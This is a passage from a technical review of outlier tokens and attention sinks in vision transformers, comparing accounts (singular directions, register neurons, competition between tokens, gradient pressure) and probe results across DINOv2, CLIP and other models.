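These artifacts are probably not the same as outlier tokens. Yang's group used ViT-B models by default, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found no outliers in the feature maps of DINOv2 ViT-B. The group says that the artifacts in small and base models do not stand out by their norms, and presents this as evidence against the idea that only large models are affected. But a pattern spread over the whole grid and a few tokens with extreme norms can have different causes. CLIP models have clear outliers, yet in the table their dependence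 on position is by far the weakest.

Results with registers support the same conclusion. Registers remove outliers from the patches, but DINOv2 models with registers still had weak artifacts. When Yang's group removed these too, the LOST score of the public ViT-B with registers rose from 38.0 to 56.1. So the experiment without position embeddings shows where the grid-like pattern comes from, but not whether a large model without these embeddings would still develop outliers.

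Position embeddings could still help to select outliers. The tokens of two identical patches of sky differ only in their position embeddings when they enter the network. If a later process amplifies this small difference, it could determine which patch becomes an outlier.

### Competition between candidate tokens

In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues argue that candidate tokens in CLIP ViT-L/14 suppress one another through attention until two or three of them become outliers. The model has 24 layers, counted here from 0.

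Their measure of suppression is the mean projection of what token $j$ contributes onto the direction of token $i$:

$$P_{i,j}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\langle x_i,\,V_{h,j}\rangle}{\|x_i\|}$$

$H$ is the number of heads, $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$, and $V_{h,j}$ is the vector that token $j$ passes on through head $h$, expressed in the same space as $x_i$. A negative $P_{i,j}$ means that attending to $j$ shortens $x_i$. For example, with one head, if $x_i$ is (10, 0) and $j$ passes on (−2, 1), then $P_{i,j}$ is −2. If $i$ gives $j$ half of its attention, (−1, 0.5) is added to $x_i$, and its norm falls from 10 to about 9. The formula leaves out the attention weights, so it measures how strongly $j$ would suppress a token that attends to it, rather than how much suppression occurs.

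Lu's group divides the process into three phases.

- In layers 9 and 10, the projections between candidates are strongly negative. A candidate's projection onto itself is negative too, so attending to itself may partly shrink it.
- In layers 11 and 12, the winners become very large and draw a large share of the attention from all tokens, while the suppression fades.
- From layer 13 on, the winners stay large but no longer suppress other tokens. Their value vectors are now much smaller than average, so they contribute little to the tokens that attend to them.

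The group describes the first phase as a feedback loop in which a slightly larger token weakens competing tokens and grows further as they shrink. But because of layer normalization, a token's early advantage must come mainly from its vector's direction rather than its length, although greater length could still make the token harder to shrink.

The attention maps also show that in layers 9 and 10, the tokens about to become outliers attend strongly to themselves and to [CLS], a pattern the work on register neurons did not examine. These tokens may therefore avoid much of the averaging with other tokens, as full stops do in language models, although the maps come from a single image.

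To separate the contributions of attention and the MLPs, Lu's group ran the model without attention in layers 9 to 12. Some tokens still reached very high norms, which the group attributed mainly to the MLPs of layers 11 and 12. However, these tokens only partly overlapped with the outliers in the unaltered model. The group then blocked attention to chosen tokens in layers 9 and 10 only and ran layers 11 and 12 without any attention. This produced the same outliers as blocking attention to those tokens in all four layers. Attention in layers 9 and 10 therefore seems to select the outliers from a pool already determined by earlier layers.

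### Removing the winners

The competition account predicts that when the winning tokens are removed, other candidates will take their place. Lu's group tested this by running layers 0 to 8 once and then layers 9 to 13 repeatedly. After each run of layers 9 to 13, they looked for a patch token that received more attention from [CLS] in layer 13 than [CLS] gave to itself. If they found one, they blocked all attention to it and ran those layers again, stopping when no token met the criterion.

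Each time, a previously ordinary token became large and replaced the old attention sink. The replacements appeared in a rough order, and a token became an outlier only after enough of those ahead of it were gone. The network thus has a ranking of possible outliers, and only the top two or three appear in an unaltered run.

A replacement could also appear simply because softmax redistributes the blocked token's attention. If that token had 90% of the attention, blocking it multiplies all the remaining weights by ten. Lu's group therefore tried a second version, which leaves all the weights unchanged but deletes the chosen tokens' contributions. Other tokens still became larger over several rounds, so those contributions had been limiting their growth.

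A third version tests whether suppression works in both directions. In layers 9 and 10, the group deleted the strongest outlier's contribution to all other tokens but left its attention to itself unchanged. After layer 9, the outlier was unchanged and its rivals were larger than usual. After layer 10, the outlier was smaller than in the unaltered model, and by layer 13 it was much smaller. Since nothing else in its input had changed, the stronger rivals must have shrunk it.

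These tests are good evidence for competition in CLIP ViT-L/14. Lu's group reports the same qualitative patterns in other pretrained models but analyses only this one in detail. The account also does not explain how patches become candidates. Plain patches probably become candidates more often, which one could test by checking whether the order of replacement follows how similar patches are to their neighbours.

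### The layers where outliers emerge

The three causal accounts rest on different models, and the outliers emerge at different depths in them. The table counts layers from 0.

| Model | Layers | Where outliers emerge | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 12 | MLP of layer 6 | *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 24 | MLPs of layers 11 and 12 | *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* |
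| Supervised ViT-L | 24 | after layer 11 | Yu and colleagues |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 24 | MLP of layer 17 | *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 40 | around layer 15 | Darcet and colleagues, Wang and colleagues |

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* gives layer 13 for CLIP ViT-L, which is probably layer 12 in this numbering. The groups also used different criteria, such as a jump in the largest norm or the first visible defects in a feature map, so a difference of one or two layers means little.

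Outliers emerge about halfway through the CLIP models, three quarters of the way through DINOv2 ViT-L, and less than halfway through DINOv2 ViT-g. The two DINOv2 models differ even though Oquab's team distilled ViT-L from ViT-g. Distillation trains a model to match another model's outputs, not its individual layers, so outliers need not form at the same depth in both.

Attention sinks exist before the outliers do. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) recorded which token received the most attention in each layer of DINOv2 ViT-L, DINOv2 ViT-g and an OpenCLIP ViT-L/16. In all three, it was [CLS] in the early layers and a patch token in the deeper ones. Future outliers in CLIP also attend strongly to [CLS]. Together, these findings suggest that future outliers may copy something from [CLS] that later makes them attract attention. Nobody has tested this,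 but a simple test would be to block attention from the candidate patches to [CLS] in layers 9 and 10.

### What each account explains

The accounts overlap less than their titles suggest, because each concentrates on a different part of the process.

| Account | Direction of the outlier | Source of the high norm | Choice of patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular directions | leading left singular vector of the linearized layers | strong stretching along this direction | not explained |
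| Register neurons | large output weights in a few fixed dimensions | high activations of a few neurons | patches where these neurons activate, for unknown reasons |
| Competition | not explained | MLPs of layers 11 and 12 | attention between candidates in layers 9 and 10 |

Neurons and singular directions could easily be two descriptions of one mechanism. Suppose a single neuron, with input weights $r$ and output vector $w$, dominates an MLP. While active, it adds roughly $(r^\top h)\,w$ to a token with normalized vector $h$. This is the same as multiplying $h$ by the matrix $w r^\top$, whose leading right and left singular vectors point along $r$ and $w$, with singular value $\|w\|\,\|r\|$. The neuron's input weights would then be the direction that triggers the outlier, and its output vector would be the direction of the outlier itself.

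Language models provide evidence for such a connection. In the gated MLP of Llama 2 7B, neuron $i$ adds approximately

$$d_{k,i}\,(g_i^\top h)(u_i^\top h)$$

to dimension $k$ of a token with a massive activation, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights and $d_{k,i}$ is its output weight. Sun and colleagues found that the dimensions with massive activations have extremely large output weights from certain neurons, and that $g_i$ and $u_i$ are nearly parallel for these neurons. If both point along a direction $s$, the product is proportional to $(s^\top h)^2$. This gives the strong response to one direction that they observed for the whole MLP. A few neurons with unusual weights can thus produce a trigger direction, at least in text models.

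Competition could be an earlier step in which attention in layers 9 and 10 weakens the trigger component in most candidates, leaving only two or three with enough of it to activate the neurons in the next MLPs. This combined account is consistent with the experiments but remains an inference, because no group has looked for register neurons, singular directions and suppression in the same vision transformer.

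### Where the accounts could conflict

The accounts may conflict on how quickly the norms grow. Wang and colleagues describe gradual growth in DINOv2, whereas *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports a jump at a single MLP. Both may be right, since the first description is based on ViT-g and the second on ViT-L. The 45 register neurons selected in ViT-L are also spread over layers 12 to 17, which suggests that several layers help set up the jump.

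*SINDER* states that the defects depend only on the weights of the trained network, not on the input image. This can be true of the outliers' direction but not of their location, which changes from image to image. If attention between candidates selects the outliers, the single-token approximation omits the step that determines where they appear.

The register-neuron and competition accounts could conflict on timing. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the activation maps of some neurons match the future outliers before any norm has jumped. If neurons in CLIP ViT-L/14 were already active in layer 8 only on the two or three patches that eventually become outliers, attention would have nothing left to select in layers 9 and 10. The two accounts would agree if the neurons were active on all the candidate patches in layer 8 and only later narrowed to the eventual outliers. Lu's group did not record the activations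 of individual neurons.

Jiang et al. created heart-shaped patterns of outliers by editing register neurons. This is compatible with suppression leaving two or three outliers in CLIP, because the edit sets the activations directly and so bypasses any earlier competition. It shows that many outliers can persist together in later layers, as one would expect if suppression stops after the outliers have formed. DINOv2 ViT-g is harder to reconcile with a general theory of competition, because about six of its 256 patches become outliers. Suppression there would have to be weaker or more local than in CLIP.

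### A test that would join them

The most direct test would check whether register neurons write along the singular defect direction of the same model. DINOv2 ViT-L is a good choice, because its register neurons are known and its singular direction can be calculated from the weights. Let $w_n$ be the output vector of register neuron $n$ in layer 17, $\bar a_n$ its average activation on outliers, and $\Lambda$ the factors by which DINOv2 scales the MLP's output in each dimension. The neurons together add

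$$r=\sum_n \bar a_n\,\Lambda w_n$$

to an outlier. The angle $\theta$ between this vector and the singular defect direction $u$, which has length 1, follows from

$$\cos\theta=\frac{|u^\top r|}{\|r\|}.$$

Random neurons from the same layer, with the same activations, would be a fairer comparison than random directions. Random directions would be nearly perpendicular to $u$, but the outputs of many neurons might point slightly towards it. For register neurons in layers 12 to 16, one would multiply their contributions by the matrices of the intervening layers before measuring the angle, since later layers may change what these neurons write.

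A small angle would show that the two accounts describe the same direction, but not that this direction creates the outliers. In language models, a layer that removes the high norm can match the outlier direction better than the layer that creates the high norm. One could test this by removing only the component along $u$ from the register neurons' output vectors, and separately removing a random component of the same size. If only the first removal made the outliers disappear, then the neurons would create outliers by writing along the singular direction. A large angle would instead suggest that the neurons write a different signal, which later layers convert into the outlier. This is plausible in OpenCLIP, where all ten selected neurons come before the jump in norm.

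The removal test could connect both accounts to competition. Researchers could find the register neurons of CLIP ViT-L/14, block the strongest outlier in layers 9 and 10, and record where the neurons activate. If competition works by controlling these neurons, they should activate on the token that replaces the outlier, and blocking that token should move the activations to the next candidate. If a replacement formed without these neurons activating, the network would have a second way of producing outliers, and switching off a few neurons would not remove every outlier.

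## How model size, training length and training method matter

Trigger directions, register neurons and competition between tokens explain how a trained network turns a patch into an outlier, but not why only some networks learn to do this. Most of the evidence on that question comes from comparing models of different sizes, models trained by different methods, and the same model at different stages of training.

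### Size and training length in DINOv2

Darcet and colleagues compared patch-token norms in DINOv2 models of six sizes, from Tiny to giant, and found outliers only in the three largest: Large, Huge and giant. Large has about 300 million parameters, compared with about 86 million for Base, the next size down. In ViT-g, the outliers appeared only after a third of the training run, so they are not left over from the random initial weights.

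These results don't separate the effect of model size from that of training length, since a ViT-B might develop outliers if it trained for much longer. A distilled model doesn't necessarily develop outliers when its teacher has them. Oquab's team distilled the public ViT-S and ViT-B from ViT-g, which has outliers, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found none in either student.

*DINOv3* extends the range to 7 billion parameters. Without registers, its model had high-norm patches on sky and other plain background after 150,000 iterations. The final model, which had registers, trained for 1 million iterations, so outliers can appear within the first 15% of a run of that length. This figure is hard to compare with the one third in DINOv2, because both fractions depend on how long the developers chose to train.

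Registers removed these outliers, but a few dimensions still became very large on all patches in all images. These values grew with depth and throughout training. Penalizing them during training lowered performance, but removing them from the trained model had little effect. Like the one large dimension in MAE, they raise the norms of all patches together, so they don't create outlier tokens. Rising norms during training therefore indicate outliers only if the norms of some patches rise well above the rest.

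### Other training methods and architectures

Darcet and colleagues saw outliers in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III at size Base as well as Large. They concluded that the training method also matters, but could not identify which part of it was responsible. The table combines their results with those of Baxevanakis and colleagues.

| Training method | Small | Base | Large and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | no outliers | no outliers | not examined |
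| DINOv2 | no outliers | no outliers | outliers, but ViT-L is disputed |
| DeiT-III | unclear | outliers | outliers |
| OpenCLIP | not examined | outliers | outliers |

In OpenCLIP, the relation with size may be reversed. ViT-B had at least as many high-norm tokens as the much larger ViT-H, and its norms were higher. The difference in norms is weaker evidence than the token count, since models can differ in their overall scale of norms.

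Size alone therefore can't be the cause. Each training method might have its own size threshold, which DINOv2 reaches between Base and Large and OpenCLIP reaches at a smaller size. But the models also differ in data, patch size and training length, so the table can't show which of these factors sets the threshold.

Darcet and colleagues trained their own DeiT-III and DINOv2 models on ImageNet-22k, and an OpenCLIP model on licensed images with captions. Without registers, all three developed outliers. Outliers can therefore arise in training with labels, with captions or with neither, and DINOv2 can develop them without its 142 million curated images.

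*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) compared attention maps from public models and also found a difference between training methods. Artifacts seriously obscured the DeiT-III and CLIP maps, while the DINOv2 map had one suspicious patch. The comparison covers attention, not norms, so it doesn't show that DINOv2 has fewer outlier tokens.

High-norm tokens also occur outside the standard architecture. Baxevanakis and colleagues found two separate groups of norms in every size of PVT except the smallest, b0. These include PVT-b2, which has only 25.4 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as ViT-L. The high-norm tokens in PVT-b2 cluster in confined areas. In Swin, high-norm tokens cover patches that belong together in the picture rather than isolated spots.

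Neither architecture has a [CLS] token, and both average the final patch tokens to represent the image. High-norm tokens can therefore evidently form without a [CLS] token to exchange information with. However, it is doubtful that these are the same phenomenon as the outliers in DINOv2 ViT-g, which prefer plain areas and do not keep their position, because PVT-b2's high-norm tokens show no such preference and do keep their position.

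### The top 2% of a model without outliers

Baxevanakis and colleagues count the top 2% of norms in every model as outliers, so this rule can't show whether size or training changes the number of outliers. They avoid this problem when judging which models have outliers, because they use maps and distributions of norms instead. The rule does affect their probes and their comparisons of patches with neighbouring patches.

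Counting the top 2% of tokens by norm as outliers can mislabel tokens in either direction. If only 0.5% of a model's tokens were real outliers, three quarters of the top 2% would be ordinary tokens, and any difference between the groups would look smaller than it is. If 5% were real outliers, three fifths of those outliers would be counted as normal. The rule works fairly well for DINOv2 ViT-g, where Darcet's group measured 2.37%, because it misses only about one outlier in six.

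DINOv2 ViT-S has no outliers, but position predictions and pixel reconstructions were still less accurate when made from the 2% of tokens with the highest norms than from the other tokens. Finding less local information in the highest-norm tokens is therefore not enough to show that they are outliers.

Varma and colleagues selected the tokens with the top 2.37% of norms in layer 8 of DINOv2 ViT-S, but that percentage came from the output of ViT-g, a model about fifty times as large. If layer 8 has no separate group of high-norm tokens, their results describe ordinary tokens with the largest norms.

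Classifying models as simply having or lacking outliers can be misleading, as DeiT3-S shows. Most of its norms lie between 200 and 900, in a single group with a tail reaching 1,400. Baxevanakis and colleagues list it among the small models with outliers, but their appendix describes the result as visual noise rather than clear artifacts. Its highest norms are perhaps two or three times the typical norm, compared with roughly ten times in DINOv2 ViT-g. OpenCLIP-B has two distinct groups of norms, so it is much better evidence that a model below 300 million parameters can develop outliers.

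### The disagreement over DINOv2 ViT-L

Published results for DINOv2 ViT-L appear to conflict. Baxevanakis and colleagues found attention spots without matching high norms, whereas *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* links the attention sinks to high-norm outliers. Both groups used public models trained on the same 142 million images, so training data can't explain the discrepancy.

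The groups' results could differ because they measured the norms at different points. Jiang's group located the outliers at the output of layer 22, before the norms drop in the last layer, layer 23. Baxevanakis's group compared the last layer's attention map with the norms at its output. Layer 23 computes its attention from the tokens it receives from layer 22, then its attention block and MLP add their updates to those tokens. The norm map shows the tokens after these updates. If the updates cancel most of an outlier's norm, the outlier will still be bright in the attention map but look ordinary in the norm map.

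For example, suppose a token has one coordinate of 200 and its other coordinates have a combined norm of 50. The token's norm is then about 206. If layer 23 adds −190 to the large coordinate, the norm falls to about 51, even though the token was an outlier when it entered the layer and received attention as one.

This explanation is an inference, since neither group compared the two measurements on the same patches. It is plausible partly because language models routinely cancel their massive activations. In all seven models that Sun and colleagues traced, one or a few late blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 3 8B, the last block does this, so measuring only the output would miss the massive activations.

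The evidence in the reassessment's appendix is mixed. Baxevanakis and colleagues examined the norms in ViT-L block by block, and the maps became worse after the middle blocks, as expected if outliers form around layer 17. But the maps then improved for a few blocks before artifacts dominated again, which a single drop in norm at the end can't explain. A few high-norm tokens also remained in the final maps. The last layer may therefore reduce the norms of some outliers much more than others. It may also behave differently in other networks, because the ViT-L that Darcet and colleagues trained on ImageNet-22k had clear outliers at its output.

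One could settle this by checking the norms, at the output of layer 22, of the patches that receive the most [CLS] attention in layer 23. If these norms were all high, the "high-attention tokens" would be outliers whose norms the reassessment had measured too late. Any patches with ordinary norms would be real attention sinks that are not outliers.

In DINOv2 ViT-S, some tokens have unusually long keys in the last layer but mostly ordinary norms at the output. The long keys don't prove that the tokens themselves had high norms, because the network computes keys from normalized tokens. But outliers could still form and disappear before the output, so it is worth checking token norms in the earlier layers of the smaller DINOv2 models too.

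### Coarse supervision as a cause

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, attribute artifacts to "lazy aggregation", in which a network uses background patches unrelated to the subject as a shortcut for representing the whole image. They attribute this behavior to global attention and overly coarse supervision. A loss on the whole image depends only on the network's final summary, so it doesn't directly train the network to keep information about the subject on the subject's own patches.

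Much of the pattern across training methods fits this account. DeiT-III and OpenCLIP train only on image-level targets and develop outliers at ViT-B size. DINOv2 adds a loss on individual patches and develops them only in larger models, and MAE, which has only a patch loss, develops none. DINO is an exception because it has only an image-level loss but no outliers. The DINO models in these comparisons are no larger than ViT-B, so a larger one might still develop them. Training the same ViT-B with and without DINOv2's patch loss would test the account much better than comparing finished models does.

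The group's remedy controls which patch features enter the [CLS] token, and it improved results on 12 benchmarks under all three kinds of supervision. This suggests that the shortcut is harmful, but not that it causes high norms. Coarse supervision might explain why background tokens pick up information about the image, but it doesn't obviously explain why their norms are ten times as large.

### Gradient pressure at attention sinks

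*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* proposes a reason for the length, based on language models. During training, an error signal called the gradient runs backwards through the network and determines how the weights change. Attention passes this signal back with the same weights that it used to mix the value vectors. If token $t$ gives token $s$ the weight $a_{ts}$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the attention output of token $t$, then the value vector of $s$ receives

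$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L}=\sum_t a_{ts}\,g_t.$$

A token that attracts a lot of attention therefore receives a large gradient. If 256 tokens each give one patch 90% of their attention, the attention weights in its gradient sum add up to about 230, compared with about 1 if attention were spread evenly. In the language models the study measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

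A large norm reduces this pressure. The normalization before each block divides a token by its size, and the gradient shrinks in the same proportion on its way back. The study proves that the normalization multiplies the gradient by at most

$$\frac{\|\gamma\|_\infty}{\mathrm{rms}(x)},$$

where $\|\gamma\|_\infty$ is the largest learned scale factor and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the token's coordinates. For a token ten times as long, this limit is ten times lower. The high norm would then protect earlier layers from an overly strong signal during training, and it might have no use at all in the finished network.

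To test this, the study trained models in which each value vector $v$ is multiplied by $\|v\|^2/(\|v\|^2+C)$, with a learned constant $C$. This weakens the gradient mainly for short value vectors, which sinks usually have. In a model with 300 million parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times to 5.6 times the average of other early tokens. The token remained a strong attention sink, but its norm was much lower.

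A second version applied the change only to the gradient and left the value vectors unchanged. It also reduced the massive activations, while substantial sinks remained. Because this version computed its output with the same formula as the ordinary model, the result is good evidence that gradient pressure helps cause massive activations in these models.

The study covers only language models similar to Llama and does not establish whether the mechanism applies to multimodal transformers. Parts of the argument should apply to images. The sum above holds for any pattern of attention, including one in which all patches attend to one another, and layer normalization weakens gradients in vision transformers in much the same way. However, the sink in a text is usually the first token, whereas in images it falls on different patches. A vision transformer would therefore have to learn to increase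 the norm of whichever patch token becomes the sink, perhaps through its register neurons.

The account predicts that attention sinks develop before high norms during training. In a trained OpenCLIP model, norms jump just before the layers where the [CLS] token's attention becomes concentrated, but this doesn't contradict the prediction because it is an order across layers, not over training. Darcet's group reported when high norms appear during DINOv2's training, but not when attention sinks do. Measuring both at the same checkpoints would be a fairly easy way to test the prediction.

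### Training changes that affect norms and sinks differently

If attention sinks put pressure on a network to develop high norms, the two should often occur together, but sinks could also occur without high norms if the network relieves the pressure in another way. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter language models, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how widespread attention sinks are.

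| Training run | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 100 billion tokens | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 200 billion tokens | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
| Attention heads of width 8 instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss only on positions from 1,024 onwards | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Doubling the training length made sinks more common but halved the largest activation, whereas Bondarenko's group had expected extreme activations to keep growing as training continues. Outliers appear late in DINOv2's training, but this result is evidence against a general rule that longer training produces higher norms.

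Removing weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, more than tripled the largest activation, even though sinks became rarer. The extra normalization removed most of the massive activations, because it limits how much a block can add to the residual stream, but it barely affected the sinks.

Head width had the strongest effect on both measures together. Sun's group argues that wider heads have more room to keep the sink's key apart from the others. Head width can't explain why DINOv2 develops outliers between Base and Large, since the heads in both sizes are 64 dimensions wide. The number of heads could contribute, as it rises from 12 in ViT-B to 16 in ViT-L and 24 in ViT-g. In the language models, increasing the number of heads from 8 to 32 tripled the largest activation. But larger vision transformers also have more layers and longer token vectors, and no comparison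 so far separates these factors.

All of these training runs used text. If the results carried over to images, a vision transformer with extra normalization after each block would still have bright spots in its attention maps, but its norms would be ordinary. The closest experiment in vision used a small ViT from Bondarenko's group, in which a single extra normalization after the patch embedding greatly reduced the largest activation. *DINOv3* instead added an explicit key and value bias to attention, which had eliminated massive activations in GPT-2. In its 7-billion-parameter vision model, the bias made high-norm patches rarer, but some remained after 150,000 iterations. Either the model had not yet learned to rely fully on the bias, or large vision transformers develop outliers only partly because they need a bias.

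## Whether outlier tokens carry information about the particular image

In DINOv2 ViT-g, outlier tokens point in almost the same direction in every image, yet a linear probe can often identify an image's class from a single outlier token. A short calculation shows how both findings can be true.

### What fits into 5.5 degrees

Wang and colleagues averaged the outliers within each image and found that these averages lay 5.5 degrees apart. Suppose each average is the sum of a component along one common direction and a deviation from it, and that the deviations in different images are unrelated. If every average lies at an angle $\varphi$ from the common direction, then

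$$\cos 5.5^\circ=\cos^2\varphi,$$

which gives $\varphi\approx 3.9^\circ$. At the mean outlier norm of 434.0, the component that varies between images has a length of $434.0\times\sin 3.9^\circ\approx 29$. Normal patch tokens have a mean norm of 57.6, so the varying part of an outlier is about half as long as an entire normal token.

An example with three coordinates shows why the angle hides this. The vectors (433, 29, 0) and (433, 0, 29) are only 5.4 degrees apart, but once the shared 433 is gone, the remainders are at right angles. A linear probe can ignore the shared part in much the same way. If an outlier is $c+d$, where $c$ is constant and $d$ varies with the image, the probe's score for a class is

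$$w^\top(c+d)+b=w^\top d+(w^\top c+b).$$

The term in brackets is the same for every image, so only $d$ affects how the scores differ between images. The probe can also amplify $d$ by learning large weights for it.

Most of the variation between image averages seems to be common to all the outliers in an image, rather than the result of random differences between individual tokens. Two outliers from the same image were 3.1 degrees apart, and averaging shrinks such differences. Even with only two outliers per image, these differences would account for about a sixth of the squared angle between image averages.

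These figures are estimates from published averages, and nobody has measured the varying part directly. The variation also may not carry information about what the image shows. It could reflect overall brightness or the number of outliers, for instance. If it all lay along one direction, it could not distinguish 1,000 classes. The angles show only that outlier tokens could carry image-specific content.

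### What layer normalization leaves

If layer normalization scaled all dimensions equally, the varying part of an outlier would stay at about 7% of the total length ($\sin 3.9^\circ$). The next block would then receive a much weaker image-specific part from an outlier than from a normal token.

The 7% could be far too low, however, because the learned scales differ between dimensions. Lappe and Giese found that in the penultimate layer of the DINOv2 ViT-g with registers, the same register had the highest norm in every image. Its vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, so by the calculation above, only about 3% of its length varies. But a few extreme dimensions dominated the similarity, and layer normalization scaled them down before attention.

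The effect on the estimate could be large. If the constant part of an outlier lay entirely in a few dimensions whose learned scales were a tenth of the others, and the varying part lay elsewhere, the varying part's share of the normalized vector would rise from 7% to 56%.

Lappe and Giese add that keys and values are linear maps of the normalized token, so the network can learn to ignore the extreme dimensions, just as a probe can. In their view, the earlier groups reached opposite conclusions because Wang's group compared whole vectors by angle, while Darcet's group fitted linear maps. This explains how the findings can both be true, but their plot shows activations averaged over images, so it doesn't show how much the remaining dimensions vary between images.

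### Reading the class from one token

Later probes leave little doubt that the varying part contains information about the image's class. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports these percentage accuracies for linear classifiers on DINOv2 ViT-L.

| Token | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 85.6 | 93.4 |
| Outlier | 84.5 | 92.8 |
| Test-time register | 84.5 | 93.0 |
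| Trained register | 83.1 | 93.0 |
| Central patch | 73.3 | 88.1 |

The central patch is a strong baseline because photographers tend to put the main object in the middle. The outlier token still scores 11 points higher on ImageNet, within about a point of [CLS].

The test-time register starts as a vector of zeros, so any information the probe finds in it must have entered while the model processed the image. Some could come from the activations that Jiang's group copied onto the register, but 45 neurons are unlikely to supply so much detail. Most of it probably came through attention. If so, any extra token that attends to the image through all the layers might come to encode the class, even if its norm is never high. Probing an added token that never receives the high activations would test this.

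The average of all patch tokens predicts an image's class about as accurately as an outlier token does. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.4% accuracy for this average in DINOv2 ViT-L and 84.5% for the test-time register. An outlier therefore seems to collect class information that is otherwise spread across the grid. If the average included outliers, though, part of its accuracy may come from them.

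Baxevanakis and colleagues extended the test to six models, again using their top-2% rule. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. For Swin and PVT, the last column shows accuracy for the average of the final tokens.

| Model | Normal token | Outlier token | [CLS] or average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 50.04 | 68.33 | 81.56 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.22 | 69.48 | 75.77 |
| DeiT3-M | 69.18 | 78.96 | 81.08 |
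| DINOv2-S | 55.61 | 57.00 | 74.81 |
| Swin-S | 74.12 | 76.16 | 82.01 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.29 | 63.54 | 80.89 |

Outliers lead by 10 to 18 points in the first three models. DINOv2-S, which has no real outliers, serves as a control, and its highest-norm tokens lead by only 1.4 points. So having one of the highest norms in a model is not enough to make a token much better at predicting the class.

The 18-point lead of outliers over normal tokens in DINOv2-G is due as much to the normal tokens' low scores as to the outliers' high ones. Its outliers score slightly lower than the *normal* tokens of DeiT3-M. DINOv2's patch loss may make normal tokens encode mainly local content, leaving them with less information about the class.

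In PVT-b2, high-norm tokens are almost 6 points worse than normal ones. What a high norm indicates also varies between models outside transformers. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) ran similar tests on two vision networks related to Mamba, an alternative to attention. Class information was concentrated in a few high-norm tokens in MambaOut but spread more evenly over the image in VMamba.

### Mixed evidence on local content

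If the storage hypothesis is right, outliers should also lose information about their own patches. The replication's results for position are less consistent than those for class. The table gives the share of exactly correct positions, the average distance in patches from the correct position, and the error in reconstructing the patch's pixels. Each cell lists the value for normal tokens first, then the value for outliers.

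| Model | Correct position | Average distance | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5% / 7.6% | 0.67 / 7.41 | 337 / 926 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% / 8.2% | 3.87 / 6.38 | 573 / 984 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% / 7.1% | 4.29 / 3.88 | 801 / 1,506 |
| Swin-S | 19.4% / 13.4% | 2.67 / 2.59 | 3,945 / 3,687 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 1.21 / 0 | 3,826 / 5,132 |

Only DINOv2-G clearly matches the prediction on both measures of position. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe finds the exact position more often for outliers than for normal tokens, but its average error is also larger. That error is 6.38 patches, while always guessing the centre of the image would give 5.35. This could happen if OpenCLIP's outliers occur more often at certain positions and the probe predicts one of these, which would sometimes be exactly right and otherwise far off. In DeiT3-M, the differences are small and point in opposite directions.

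Pixel reconstruction gives a more consistent result. The error is much higher for outliers than for other tokens in all three standard vision transformers, and Swin-S is the only model in the table where it is lower.

An experiment on misleading text provides better evidence than either probe because it tests the effect on the network's output. Jiang's group used about 1,000 photographs of objects with the name of something else written on them. CLIP chose the written label over the real one in 50.5% of cases. When the group moved the outliers onto the patches with text, that rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as the 7.6% from painting over the text. The group concluded that the network loses an outlier patch's local content rather than moving it to another token.

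### Whether registers add anything to [CLS]

Even if an outlier contains a great deal of information about the image, [CLS] may already contain all of it. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested this in DINOv2 models with four registers by training linear ImageNet classifiers on different combinations of [CLS], the registers and the average of the patch tokens.

| Input to the classifier | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
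|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] and patch average | 82.28 | 85.07 | 86.62 |
| [CLS], patch average and registers | 82.12 | 84.92 | 86.74 |
| Patch average and registers | 81.60 | 83.44 | 86.58 |

Adding the registers lowered accuracy slightly in the two smaller models and raised it by 0.12 points in ViT-L, a gain the group thinks may be due to chance. The registers therefore add almost no useful information about ImageNet classes to what the other inputs already contain.

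The registers could still carry information about the image despite this result. In ViT-L, replacing [CLS] with the registers lowered the score by only 0.04 points, as expected if both held much the same information. However, the patch average probably accounts for most of the performance in that comparison, and the table does not report a result for the patch average alone. It is also hard to show that registers add anything on this test, because the class of the main object is what [CLS] represents best. For average colour, which [CLS] is less likely to represent, Drexlin and colleagues did find that registers added some information to the patch tokens.

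Registers may be more useful when test images differ from the training images. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) compared linear classifiers trained on [CLS] and the average register with the usual ones trained on [CLS] and the average patch. The classifiers with registers did better on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches, but were slightly less accurate on ordinary ones. Classifiers that used only registers generalized poorly.

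The gain may not come from the registers' content. The average patch may hurt performance on unfamiliar images, for example by tying the prediction to typical backgrounds, in which case leaving it out would help. Comparing against a classifier that uses only [CLS] would help separate these explanations.

### Reading outliers with a language model

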